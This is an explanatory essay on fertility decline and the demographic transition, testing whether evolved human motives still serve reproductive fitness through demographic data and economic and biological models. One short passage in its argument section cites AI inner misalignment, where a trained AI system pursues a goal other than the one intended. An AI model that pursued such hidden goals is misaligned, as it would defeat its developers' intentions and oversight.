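# Fertility decline and the demographic transition as a test of whether human motivation still serves reproductive success

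## What would it mean for people to be aligned with fitness?

The demographic transition is a population's shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Women go from having six children and losing two or three of them to having two or fewer and seldom losing any. Deaths usually fall first, so the population grows fast until births fall too. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) describes how the shift has spread over the past 200 years to people of different religions, languages and economies. In many rich countries, births then kept falling. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* (Aitken, 2024) finds that fertility in the most advanced economies is well below the level at which a generation replaces itself, with no sign of recovery.

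This is odd to a biologist, because animals usually breed more when they have more food. Ruffino, Salo and colleagues (2014), in *Reproductive responses of birds to experimental food supplementation*, pooled 201 experiments in which researchers gave birds extra food. On average, the fed birds laid earlier, laid larger clutches and raised about a third more fledglings. Where food was already abundant, the extra food neither raised nor lowered breeding detectably. People in the richest societies in history average fewer than two children each, though most could feed several more. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, called the low fertility of the well-off the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of human social behaviour as a product of natural selection.

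Selection favored human motives that led to reproductive success, and one explanation for the fertility decline is that these motives no longer do. Whether the decline shows this depends a good deal on what "fitness" means and what it would take for a motive to serve fitness.

### Births and fitness

Demographers measure fertility in two main ways. The total fertility rate (TFR) is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years at the current year's birth rates for each age. It is calculated by adding up those rates, though no actual woman spends her whole life at one year's rates. Completed fertility is the average number of children that women of a given birth cohort have had by the end of their fertile years. If 1,000 women born in 1970 had borne 1,900 children by the age of 50, their completed fertility was 1.9. Replacement fertility, at which a generation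 replaces itself, is about 2.1 children per woman where mortality is low. It exceeds two because slightly fewer than half of all babies are girls and some girls die before they can become mothers. If fertility stayed at 1.4, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before.

Fitness is the expected genetic contribution of an individual or gene variant to later generations. Biologists usually measure it by counting surviving children or grandchildren, so a woman who bears five children and loses three has done less well than a woman who bears three and raises them all. Because fitness is an expected value, it can differ from the number of children a person actually has. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as the average number of offspring left by animals of a given design, so a man who dies young in a car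 crash may have had the same fitness as his twin with three children.

Genes also reach later generations through relatives. Inclusive fitness takes in an individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness: one half for a full sibling, one eighth for a cousin. The biologist William Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, restate his rule, by which selection favours a helpful act when

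*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* the number the relative gains and *r* their relatedness. An aunt who forgoes one child, and whose help lets her sister raise three more than she otherwise would, comes out ahead, since ½ × 3 − 1 = ½. Only the three children that her help added enter the sum. Nieces and nephews who would have lived anyway do not, so a childless person with a large extended family cannot simply claim the relatives' children as fitness.

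Relative fitness is fitness compared with the population average, and it determines whether a gene variant becomes more or less common. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for the simple case of asexual reproduction: a variant's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by *w*/*w̄*, its own fitness divided by the mean. The same ratio applies to a rare variant in people. If its carriers average 1.6 surviving children in a population that averages 1.4, the variant's share grows by a seventh each generation. The number of carriers still falls by a fifth, because each child has only an even chance of inheriting the variant, so each carrier has an average of 0.8 children who carry it. A variant can therefore spread through a shrinking population. If everyone's fertility falls by the same proportion, relative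 fitness stays the same.

Human children need years of care and food after birth, and Sear (2015) notes in *Evolutionary Contributions to the Study of Human Fertility* that maximizing reproductive success need not mean producing as many offspring as the body can. Suppose a mother in a poor village has eight children and can expect half to survive, so she raises four on average. If she instead had six, spaced further apart, and three-quarters survived, she would raise four and a half on average. This is one form of the quantity–quality trade-off, the choice between having more children and investing more in each. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* cites a suggestion that differences in child survival mattered more than differences in births for most of human evolution, because women varied relatively little in how many children they bore.

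According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, high fertility before the demographic transition often reduced children's chances of survival, but rarely so much that a couple would have raised more survivors by having fewer births. In a country where nearly every child survives, having only one or two cannot increase the number who survive, so any fitness gain from small families would have to appear in a later generation.

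### Two ways to model a fitness-shaped mind

Researchers who agree that selection shaped the human mind disagree about what kind of mind it produced. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) see a split across all of biology between those who explain behaviour by the conditions in which it evolved and those who look for its present fitness benefits.

Symons, Tooby and Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, belong to the first camp. In their view, selection left people with many proxy motives, such as desires for sex, status or the care of infants. A proxy motive is a desire that tended to raise fitness in past environments without being a desire for fitness itself. Symons points out that the taste for sugar is likewise an adaptation, whether or not it benefits anyone today. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides describe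 people as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. People's evolved mechanisms contain goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but surely not having as many offspring as possible. If Susan salts her eggs, an evolutionary psychologist asks how a liking for salt met people's needs in the Pleistocene, rather than how salting her eggs raises Susan's fitness.

People have no general desire for descendants, though one would seem a simpler design. Symons borrows an analogy to explain why. A brain that ran on the rule "maximize your offspring" would be like a chess program whose only instruction was "win", which gives no help in telling a good move from a bad one. Tooby and Cosmides think that such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), holds that it is possible in principle,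 because a mind with enough knowledge could care about fitness alone and work out that it needed to eat. But evolution cannot redesign a brain from scratch, and animals were learning from quick rewards, such as the taste of fat, long before any of them could reason about consequences. Yudkowsky's view seems the safer of the two, since the chess analogy shows only that wanting to win is not enough to play well, not that no player could want to win.

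Behavioural ecologists, the second camp, model people as if they maximized fitness. Cully and Shenk (2024), in *Ecological Evolutionary Demography*, expect individuals to make choices, consciously or unconsciously, that tend towards the greatest lifetime reproductive success their circumstances allow. The best choice varies with the setting. People commonly marry early and men often take several wives where land is plentiful but labour is scarce, as in many societies that live by small-scale gardening. Where land is the limit, as in intensive farming, marriage is more often monogamous and parents invest more in fewer children. The "as if" is deliberate, and the model specifies little about the mental processes behind these choices. Wild and West, who defend this approach for organisms in general, call it a useful approximation.

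Low fertility does not greatly surprise evolutionary psychologists, because their theory does not predict that old motives will produce many children in a world of contraceptives and salaried careers. Behavioural ecologists have to find either a hidden fitness benefit to small families or some feature of modern life that makes people miscalculate. Symons fairly complains that this search produces ad hoc stories about why some apparently harmful behaviour might be adaptive. But evolutionary psychology has its own weakness: if its proponents take large families as evidence that the old motives are working and small ones as evidence that they are misfiring, no birth rate could count against the theory unless it specifies which motives respond to which conditions. Colleran found almost no theoretical work on fertility decline by evolutionary psychologists.

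### The argument under test

The case for a break between motives and fitness is short:

1. Natural selection favoured motives that raised fitness, and human motives are largely its product.
2. People in rich societies now leave fewer descendants than they could.
3. So their motives no longer serve fitness.

Writers on AI care about this argument because selection for fitness seems to have produced minds that pursue other things. They fear inner misalignment, in which a trained AI system likewise pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for.

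As it stands the argument is not valid. People may leave fewer descendants than they could because something blocks them, such as infertility or the lack of a partner, while their motives push the same way as ever. "Could" is loose as well. It might refer to what a woman's body allows, or to what a couple with a given income could manage, and only the second is a fair test of motives. The second premise also speaks of descendants, whereas birth statistics count children. Much of the dispute comes from running together four claims that need different evidence:

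1. People do not consciously aim at fitness.
2. They leave fewer descendants than the choices open to them would give.
3. Motives that once served fitness no longer do, because conditions have changed.
4. Humanity's genes or numbers will fare badly as a result.

Evidence on people's conscious aims comes from what they say they want and from what they do when fitness and the usual reasons for having children favor different choices. Someone who cared about fitness above all would be eager to donate sperm or eggs, which adds descendants and requires almost no care from the donor. Few people see donation that way, and hardly anyone disputes claim 1. But the claim matters less than it may seem to. Sear observes that every other species maximizes its reproductive success without conscious thought. Human ancestors also raised large families without any concept of fitness, so the absence of that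 concept cannot explain a fertility decline that began some 200 years ago.

Symons supports claim 2 with the everyday observation that some couples of ordinary means raise very large families and, although everyone knows this, few choose to copy them. This is good evidence that many couples could raise more children. To show that they would also have more descendants, researchers need records that follow families for several generations. They also need to compare parents of similar wealth and health, because well-off parents may have both more children and more successful ones, which would hide any disadvantage of a large family. If smaller families turned out to have more great-grandchildren, claim 2 would be false and the argument would fail. In a 2016 review of the field, Colleran reported that no evidence had yet shown such an advantage for smaller families.

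Claim 3 describes an evolutionary mismatch, in which an evolved trait lowers fitness because conditions differ from those in which it evolved. To test it, researchers would need to find out whether a trait such as striving for status went with more surviving children in older societies, whether it still does, and, if not, why the link broke. Counting the children of people alive today is not enough. Symons gives the example of fever, which may well help mammals fight infection even if the animals with the highest fevers leave the fewest young, because those animals are the sickest. Researchers would also need to rule out the rival explanation that people have small families because they copy the people around them. If that is the reason, researchers would need to study how the habit spreads through a population, because each couple's own motives would explain rather little. The two explanations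 overlap, though, since the tendency to copy others itself evolved.

The last claim, about genes or numbers, is a forecast, and the evidence for it would be population projections and measurements of which gene variants are spreading. Symons reports Tooby's remark that people cannot have behaved too badly for their fitness since the invention of farming, because there are so many more of them than before. This is a reasonable point about the last ten thousand years, but it doesn't bear on claim 2, because a population can have grown enormously while its present members have fewer children than they could raise. Population size and the spread of particular genes also need not rise or fall together. Smith and colleagues point out that models that assign only relative fitness treat population size as an external input, so they cannot show the population shrinking however low fitness falls. If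 the world's population fell from eight billion to four billion, gene variants that raised fertility could become more common throughout the decline.

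## How far has fertility fallen, and among whom?

In 1970 a woman in Mexico could expect to have about seven children. By 2014 this had fallen to around two, and by 2023 to 1.6, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. In much of Europe, a smaller fall took a century or more, but there too deaths fell first, mainly among children, and births followed. *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space* (2024) finds that transitions have become faster over time, and that a country is more likely to begin one after countries close to it have.

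Birth rates overstate how much reproduction has changed. For most of history populations grew very slowly, so the average woman, however many children she bore, left barely more than two who lived to have children themselves. That number jumped when deaths fell ahead of births. The world's total fertility rate was about 5 in 1950, and roughly a quarter of children then died before adulthood, so women had close to four surviving children each. Today they have about 2.2 births and 2.1 survivors. Births per woman have fallen by more than half since 1950, but the number of survivors has only returned to about its level before the transition. Countries where women have only one or one and a half children are the historical exception. Nearly every child there lives, but women still leave fewer surviving children than women did when a large share of children died.

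### Two paths through the transition

Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, looked for regularities in this sequence, using records from 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020. The study sets each country's crude birth rate, λ (births per 1,000 people per year), against its life expectancy at birth, *e*₀. Before the decline begins, birth rates cluster around 43. After that, most countries follow one of two curves or move from one to the other:

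Phase I: λ × *e*₀ ≈ 1,300

Phase II: λ × exp(*e*₀/17) ≈ 1,316

On the first curve, the birth rate is inversely proportional to life expectancy, so doubling life expectancy halves the birth rate. Populations on this curve grow by about 1% a year. The second curve is much steeper, with the birth rate halving for every twelve years added to life expectancy. As life expectancy rises from 60 to 80, the birth rate falls from about 39 to 12 on the second curve, but only from about 22 to 16 on the first.

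A population of constant size has λ × *e*₀ = 1,000, because if people live 80 years on average, one person in 80 dies each year and one birth must make up for it. The first curve stays above that level, so a country that followed it would keep growing. The second curve crosses it at a life expectancy of about 79. (Real populations cross somewhat earlier or later, since the birth rate also depends on how many people are of childbearing age.)

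Sweden and Italy moved down the first curve and switched to the second when life expectancy reached about 70. Myanmar has followed the first curve about a century behind the West. Iran and Kenya were close to the second curve from the start of their decline, as were most countries in Africa, South America and South Asia. Itao also interprets the post-war baby boom as part of this switch, with birth rates rising as countries left the first curve and falling again once they reached the second.

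Together with the early plateau, the curves account for 89% of the variation in birth rates, and for nearly as much in countries that Itao left out of the fitting. The procedure slightly overstates the fit, because it matches each observation to whichever of the three lines is nearest. Itao also shuffled the birth rates at random and got a far worse fit, but that shows only that birth rates and life expectancy are related, which was not in doubt. "Universal" is probably too strong a word, but the steepness of the second curve is a solid finding. It also appears in a second dataset and when Itao uses the TFR instead of the crude birth rate.

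Other vertebrates also keep λ × *e*₀ roughly constant, and Itao concludes that the first curve is a general pattern of life while the second is uniquely human. The general pattern is not very surprising, because births must roughly match deaths in any wild population that neither explodes nor dies out, and a constant λ × *e*₀ amounts to much the same thing. The second, steeper curve matters more here because births fall much faster than they need to in order to offset falling deaths, so better child survival cannot be the whole explanation. Itao's explanation is that parents shift their spending from more children to more schooling.

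### The latest national figures

The lowest rates are in East Asia. South Korea's TFR was 0.92 in 2019 and 0.72 in 2023, as *Replacement Fertility* (2024) reports. The rate then rose to 0.80 in 2025, and births were still increasing in 2026. Singapore's TFR fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025, and its government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, put China's TFR at or below one.

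Fertility is now nearly as low in several much poorer countries. The 2025 figures below for Thailand, Colombia, Iran, Mexico and Brazil come from a paper by the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) in *Terra Incognita*.

| Country or region | Total fertility rate | Year |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.80 | 2025 |
| Singapore | 0.87 | 2025 |
| Thailand | 0.87 | 2025 |
| China | 1 or below | latest |
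| Colombia | 1.01 | 2025 |
| Japan | 1.14 | 2025 |
| Iran | 1.35 | 2025 |
| Mexico | 1.51 | 2025 |
| Brazil | 1.52 | 2025 |
| United States | about 1.6 | latest |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | a little over 4 | latest |

More than two-thirds of people now live in countries with below-replacement fertility, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The main exception is sub-Saharan Africa, which has most of the countries where women still average four or more births.

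Thailand and Colombia complicate the usual statement of the puzzle, that people in rich societies have few children. Colombians are far poorer than Americans and have fewer children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say the real surprise in the data is that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. Their model splits fertility since 1950 in each of 236 countries and territories into a component common to all and a separate national trend. The common component peaked in 1978. Of the national trends, 219 are downward, and none of these has levelled off.

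The economists take this to mean that country-specific forces now drive the decline. But 219 of the 236 trends run the same way, so the countries probably share some cause that a single common component failed to capture. The economists also speculate about a shared cause, having found that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern. They suggest "modernity itself", by which they mean a society of large organisations and formal credentials, where people must give up a lot to have a third child but little to remain childless.

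### Is the world below replacement?

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also conclude that humanity is probably below replacement in 2026, for the first time. They start from the United Nations figure for the year of 2.23 children per woman. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news account of the paper, recent birth counts from Egypt, Mexico, the Philippines and other countries were lower than the UN had assumed, and including them reduces the world rate to 2.19 at most. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The economists suspect that official figures for some African countries are also too high.

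The economists also use a threshold of about 2.2 for the world, instead of the 2.1 used for rich countries, because more children die in poor countries and the ratio of boys to girls at birth differs in some countries. The finding therefore depends on 2.19 being less than 2.20. The economists say that the error in the statistics may be larger than that difference and that the exact year is unimportant. Fernández-Villaverde has given other years for when the world crossed the threshold. The summary of an interview by Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, gives 2023 as the probable year, and the essay *The Luxury of Children* (2026) gives 2025.

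The two sides hardly disagree about the present level of fertility. The UN's estimate of 2.23 is also almost at replacement level. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projects that world fertility will drop below 2.1 only around 2050. This seems much more optimistic partly because 2.1 is the threshold for rich countries.

Projections of future population differ far more. The UN's central projection has world population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak near 9 billion around 2056 if present trends continue, which is close to the UN's low scenario of a peak at 8.95 billion in 2053. Both expect decades of growth first, because the large generations born when fertility was higher are still having children. This momentum accounts for 79% of the growth that the UN projects up to 2054, according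 to figures quoted in Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and the UN's 2024 Population Projections*.

Forecasts differ on how far very low fertility will recover. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares the UN's projections with those of a neural network trained on past fertility. In 2023, 44 of the 130 populations compared had a total fertility rate below 1.5. The UN's central projection has nine of them rising above that level by 2038. The neural network also projects a modest average rise in this group, but has none of them rising above 1.5. Among 43 populations with moderately low fertility, the network projects that fourteen will drop below 1.5 by 2038, and the UN projects that seven will.

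I think the lower path is more likely than the central one, if only because the UN has recently had to revise its projections downward. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% in the UN's estimate a decade earlier, and cites faster fertility declines than expected in some of the most populous countries. Any estimate of when the peak will come depends heavily on Africa, where fertility is highest and the birth figures are among the least certain.

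Over several centuries, the timing of a fertility recovery matters more than the date of the population peak. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Long-term population projections* that if fertility never returned to replacement, the period with more than two billion people alive would last about 400 years, and four-fifths of all births, past and future, would already have happened.

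### Postponed births

Fertility as low as South Korea's shrinks a population quickly. At 0.8 children per woman, 100 adults, half of them women, have 40 children. If 20 of those are girls who grow up to have 0.8 children each, there are 16 grandchildren, and then about six great-grandchildren. In general, if fertility is *F* and nearly every child survives, each generation is about *F*/2 times the size of the one before. At the American rate of about 1.6, the same 100 adults would have 80 children and 64 grandchildren.

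This sum treats the TFR as the number of children women end up with, which at present makes fertility look lower than it is. When women have children later than their mothers did, the TFR falls below completed fertility. Suppose every woman has exactly two children, but the average age at birth rises steadily from 26 to 30 over 40 years. Women giving birth at the start were born on average 26 years earlier, and those giving birth at the end were born on average 30 years earlier. The mothers' birth years therefore span only 36 years, so 36 years' worth of births are spread over 40 years. The TFR over the period is 2 × 36/40 = 1.8, even though every woman has two children. Once the average age stops rising, the TFR returns to 2.

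A rising total fertility rate does not prove that people want more children or will have more. South Korea's increase from 0.72 to 0.80 might mean that women are having larger families, or only that they are postponing births at a slower pace than before. Researchers can't be sure which until today's young women reach their forties.

Postponement does not fully explain the low figures. Kearney and Levine find that completed fertility has fallen and childlessness has risen across successive cohorts of women in high-income countries. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that completed fertility has not rebounded after falling to low levels. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small recovery as postponement ends. They guess that fertility will be about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe,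 and that very religious societies may hold at 1.8.

They also point out that a small change in behaviour can produce such differences, because women have whole numbers of children. Completed fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3 if half of all women have one child fewer. Some who would have had one have none, some who would have had three stop at two, and most families look ordinary. Fertility of 1.3 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a country is full of people who have lost interest in children. It still matters for fitness, because many couples who stop at two could easily support a third child, and together such decisions shrink the population by a third in each generation.

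### Who has the children

Average fertility figures hide the change that most troubled evolutionary theorists, which was in how family size varies with wealth and status. Before the transition, richer and higher-status people typically had more children than poorer people, though historians have found places where the pattern was less consistent. *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier work showing that this link weakens or reverses during the transition.

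In a 1986 article, Vining called this reversal sociobiology's main theoretical problem. Sociobiologists assumed that individuals use favourable circumstances to leave more descendants, but in modern societies the people in the most favourable circumstances seemed to leave the fewest. This is harder to explain than a general decline, because if children had simply become more expensive for everyone, one would still expect the richest people to have the most.

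Later researchers found a different pattern when they counted men's and women's children separately. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, used a survey that has followed British people born in 1958. Men with higher incomes had more children, while women with higher incomes of their own had fewer. The difference among men arose because those with low incomes were more often childless. For example, if fathers averaged 2.2 children whatever they earned, but 10% of richer men and 25% of poorer men had none, richer men would average about 2.0 children and poorer men about 1.65.

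The result for women is hard to interpret because mothers often cut their working hours, so having children may lower women's income, rather than higher income leading women to have fewer children. Fatherhood might also push some men to earn more. But if the men's pattern mostly reflects who finds a partner, then status still helps men to reproduce, though less than it did in farming and herding societies. Vining's problem is smaller but remains, because men who can afford five children do not have many more than men who can afford two.

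In 2009 and 2010, Colleran and colleagues collected data on 1,995 women aged 18 to 91 in 21 villages and one town in rural Poland, where the demographic transition was still under way. Peasants had farmed the area for centuries, but it moved quickly towards wage labour after the early 1990s. About two-thirds of the women lived in households that still did some farming, but only about 4% of households lived from farming alone. Completed fertility was 3.8 children per woman, far above the national level.

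The researchers kept apart several things that people tend to lump together as "status". They measured farming wealth (land, cattle, machinery), other wealth (income, cars, computers, rooms), education (the woman's own and her parents') and how far the household took part in the labour market. Then they compared each woman with others in her own community:

| Measure | Change in number of children for a one-standard-deviation increase |
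|---|---|
| Farming wealth | 5% more |
| Other wealth | 3% more |
| Labour-market involvement | 5% fewer |
| Education | 7% fewer |

The model predicts that the most educated women have about 35% fewer children than the least educated. The estimate for other wealth is the least certain of the four, because its margin of error includes the possibility of no effect when the researchers let its link to fertility differ between communities.

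Women with more non-farming wealth also had more children if they had little education, but fewer if they were highly educated. The older pattern, in which wealthier women have more children, therefore existed alongside the modern reverse in the same villages, and the contrast was sharpest where more people still farmed. The relationship between education and fertility also varied by community. In one, the most educated women had an estimated 60% fewer children than the least educated, and in another 54% more.

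These data come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether land leads to large families or large families hold on to land. Some of the women had also not finished having children, although the researchers adjusted for age. Still, more land went with more children and more schooling with fewer, and schooling was becoming the main way to get ahead. This suggests that the reversal in rural Poland came largely from a change in the kind of status that mattered, rather than from the rich no longer having children. The researchers found no sign that the most educated women became wealthier by having fewer children, which is some evidence against the idea that they limited their families for material gain.

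The negative link between status and fertility may now be reversing. In *The Luxury of Children*, Fernández-Villaverde writes that many wealthier people and countries have higher fertility than many poorer ones, and his paper with Norrick predicts that within countries the richer and better educated will come to have more children than the rest. The recent fall in fertility has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women. If the positive link between status and family size returns, Vining's problem will seem to be solved, but mainly because the poor will have come to have even fewer children than the rich, with both below replacement.

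## How could fewer children mean more descendants?

Having fewer children need not mean leaving fewer descendants, though Vining's problem assumes it does. If a child's chance of raising a family depends on the resources its parents give it, a couple with two well-provided children might have more grandchildren than a couple with five poorly provided ones. Biologists and economists have both modelled this quantity–quality trade-off, with the biologists starting with birds.

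### Clutch size

Ornithologists once thought that clutch size, the number of eggs a bird lays at one time, was larger where more birds died because the species had to replace its losses. David Lack, a British ornithologist, objected in 1947 that natural selection acts on individuals. A bird that lays too few eggs raises fewer young than its neighbours, so the tendency to lay so few dies out. If a bird lays too many, the parents cannot feed all the chicks. Lack therefore expected birds to lay the number of eggs that leaves the most young alive, given how much food the parents can find.

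Lack tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests, so that some parents had more chicks than they had hatched and others had fewer. If birds already lay the best number of eggs, untouched broods should yield the most survivors. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, some experiments of this kind fit this prediction, but in others parents with extra chicks raised more young than parents with their original brood. Kestrels show one reason why birds might still not lay more eggs. Pairs given extra chicks raise more young that year but are less likely to survive and breed again, so their lifetime total falls. Lifetime totals matter for people too, because they usually have babies one at a time over many years and can decide after each whether to have another.

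### The best number of children

In 1974 the ecologists Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell put the trade-off in a general form. A parent divides resources *I* equally among *n* offspring, so each receives *I*/*n*. If an offspring that receives *x* has a chance *s*(*x*) of success, meaning that it survives and breeds, the expected number of successful offspring is

*R*(*n*) = *n* × *s*(*I*/*n*).

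One simple formula for the chance of success is *s*(*x*) = 1 − *k*/*x*. A child who receives *k* or less has no chance, and above that each further unit helps less than the one before. The equation then becomes *R*(*n*) = *n* − *kn*²/*I*, which is highest when *n* = *I*/(2*k*). For parents with 12 units of resources and *k* = 1, the best number of children is six:

| Children | Units for each child | Chance of success | Successful children |
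|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 50% | 3 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 25% | 2.25 |

If the parents' resources double to 24, the best number doubles to 12. Each child still receives two units, because the best amount to spend on a child is 2*k* however rich the parents are. Other formulas for *s* give the same general result, that richer parents do best by having more children and spending the same on each. This fits findings from many subsistence societies. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that wealth there, when measured as food energy, often goes with much higher reproductive success.

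Wealth alone should therefore make families larger. Richer parents do best with fewer children only if *k* rises by a larger factor than *I*. If *I* doubles to 24 while *k* rises from 1 to 4, the best number of children is three, with eight units each.

An adaptive account of small families therefore works only if the cost of a successful child has risen faster than wealth. That is a demanding condition, because incomes in rich countries have multiplied, and keeping a child alive, once the hardest part of raising one, now takes only a small share of them. The main expense would have to be something else, such as giving children the means to marry and have children of their own. A rise in *k* for everyone also can't explain why the rich would have fewer children than the poor in the same society, since *I*/(2*k*) is still higher for people with more resources. *k* would have to be higher for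 the rich, perhaps because their children compete with other rich children.

### The economic model

The economist Gary Becker arrived at a similar trade-off through different reasoning. Doepke (2014) explains in *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children* that Becker compared children to cars and houses in a 1960 paper. When households grow richer, they mostly buy a better car rather than more cars, and Becker expected parents likewise to spend more on each child, for example on private colleges and music lessons. Economists call this spending, or the health and schooling it buys, child "quality".

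Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, made the idea precise with a household budget. In slightly simplified notation it is

*I* = *πnq* + *py*,

where *n* is the number of children, *q* the quality of each, *y* everything else the household consumes, and *π* and *p* are prices. The budget multiplies number by quality because parents pay for quality once for each child. An extra child therefore costs *πq*, and an extra unit of quality for every child costs *πn*. If parents spend $10,000 a year on each child, a third child costs $10,000, and if they spend $20,000 on each, it costs $20,000. Raising spending by $1,000 per child costs $2,000 in a family of two and $5,000 in a family of five.

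Higher income can reduce the number of children even if parents like children as much as ever. Suppose that richer parents want to spend more on each child, and would want as many children as before if the cost of a child stayed the same. Spending more on each child makes an extra child more expensive, so they have fewer. With fewer children, it costs less in total to increase spending per child, so they increase it further, which makes an extra child even more expensive. Because of this feedback, a modest change in income, schooling or contraception can lead to a large fall in births.

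Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, points out that blaming small families on the high price of children is misleading, since parents choose how much to spend on their children. Even the expensive children of today's rich probably take a much smaller share of their parents' lifetime income than children did a century ago.

A rival economic explanation is that educated women have fewer children because they lose more pay when they stay at home. Lam compares the two explanations using survey data on married women in Brazil in 1984 and black women in South Africa in the late 1990s. Women with eight years of schooling had over three fewer births than women with none in Brazil, and about 0.75 fewer in South Africa. Among women with jobs, the more educated group earned about three times as much. But educated women were hardly more likely to have a job,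 so higher wages had not led many more of them to work. Their children were well ahead in school by the age of 15, which suggests that educated mothers were having fewer children and investing more in each, although these mothers may have differed in other ways too.

Twins allow a cleaner test of whether children's schooling suffers in larger families, because parents who expected a second child and got two have more children than they planned. Doepke reports that such studies found little or no effect in Norway and Israel, but did find one in developing countries. The likely reason is that rich countries provide schooling almost free. If so, the trade-off is weakest in rich countries, which weakens it as an explanation for their low fertility. But parents give children more than schooling. The anthropologist Ruth Mace (2014), in *When not to have another baby*, cites British data in which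 children with many siblings were shorter, did worse in exams and received much less of their parents' time.

In the economic model, parents maximize utility, or satisfaction, rather than fitness. Their utility depends on the number of their children, the children's quality and whatever else the parents enjoy. Suppose a couple with two children could afford a third only by giving up holidays and not paying university fees, and all three children would still grow up to have two children each. A couple maximizing fitness would have the third child, because they would then have six grandchildren instead of four, but a couple maximizing satisfaction might well decide against it.

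The economic model can explain low fertility, but it could also explain almost any other outcome. Lam remarks that if Italian women averaged six children, economists could explain that just as well. The model rules out almost nothing except that higher income or schooling would reduce both the number of children and their quality.

### When would the gain arrive?

Becker later suggested that having fewer children might increase parents' reproductive success if it let them make each child much more likely to survive and reproduce. Lam doubts this. If a couple does better by having few, well-provided children, their children should also do better by having few, so the couple would not gain extra grandchildren.

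The gap soon becomes too large to close. Suppose one family has two children per couple in each generation, another has three, and all of them survive. The second family's original couple has nine grandchildren. To match that, the first couple's two children would need four and a half children each. If they have only two each, the four grandchildren would need nearly seven each to match the other couple's 27 great-grandchildren. If those grandchildren also have two each, the eight great-grandchildren would need about ten each to match the 81 in the other family's next generation.

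This is a strong objection if people from large families reproduce as well as everyone else, but not if many of them fail to reproduce. In the example with 24 units and *k* = 4, couples do best with three children in every generation. Those who have six can give each child only four units, and none of the six succeeds. Small families can therefore leave more descendants without a later baby boom.

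It is also possible that small families don't produce more descendants and parents only behave as if they did. A couple with 24 units might act as if *k* were 4 when it is really 1. They would have three children, of whom about 2.6 would succeed on average, when twelve children would have given them an average of six successes. Researchers can't distinguish this couple from one for whom *k* really is 4 by family size alone, so they have to count the grandchildren.

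### Embodied capital

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan thinks that parents in modern economies are making this kind of mistake. He uses "embodied capital" to mean people's own strength, skill and knowledge, as opposed to wealth such as land or cattle. Foraging takes a great deal of skill, so selection should have favoured parents who adjusted how many children they had to what each child needed. These parents would keep investing in a child as long as doing so would eventually give them more descendants than having another child. Among foragers, the gains from extra food and teaching presumably ran out fairly soon.

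In a skilled labour market, the returns to investing in a child have no obvious limit, because more schooling keeps bringing higher pay. Lam suggests that the return on sending a child to college may be many times higher than any return early human parents faced. Parents whose preferences evolved under the older conditions then have one or two children and spend heavily on each. Falling child mortality strengthens the effect, since parents are less likely to lose a child they have invested in.

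On this theory, low fertility is not adaptive now. The parental rule served fitness when greater skill brought more food, which kept more children alive, but higher earnings no longer bring enough extra grandchildren to make up for having fewer children. The theory therefore predicts that people with more children will have more grandchildren, as Kaplan and colleagues found among men in Albuquerque. It combines the two approaches to the evolved mind, because it starts with a calculation of trade-offs and ends in an evolutionary mismatch.

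The main weakness is that there is little evidence of the rule operating before the demographic transition, when parents seldom had more descendants by having fewer children, except by spacing births to protect infants. It is therefore hard to see how selection could have produced a finely tuned rule for limiting births. Kaplan could fairly reply that spacing births is itself a way of investing more in each child, but waiting three years before the next baby is very different from stopping at one.

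Investment in children also can't explain why some people have none. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* gives a broader version of the theory, in which people weigh fertility against investment in their own embodied capital as well as their children's.

This covers people who put off having children for a career and then find it is too late. But they are investing in themselves, so it is no longer a trade-off between the number and quality of children.

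### Herds, land and heirs

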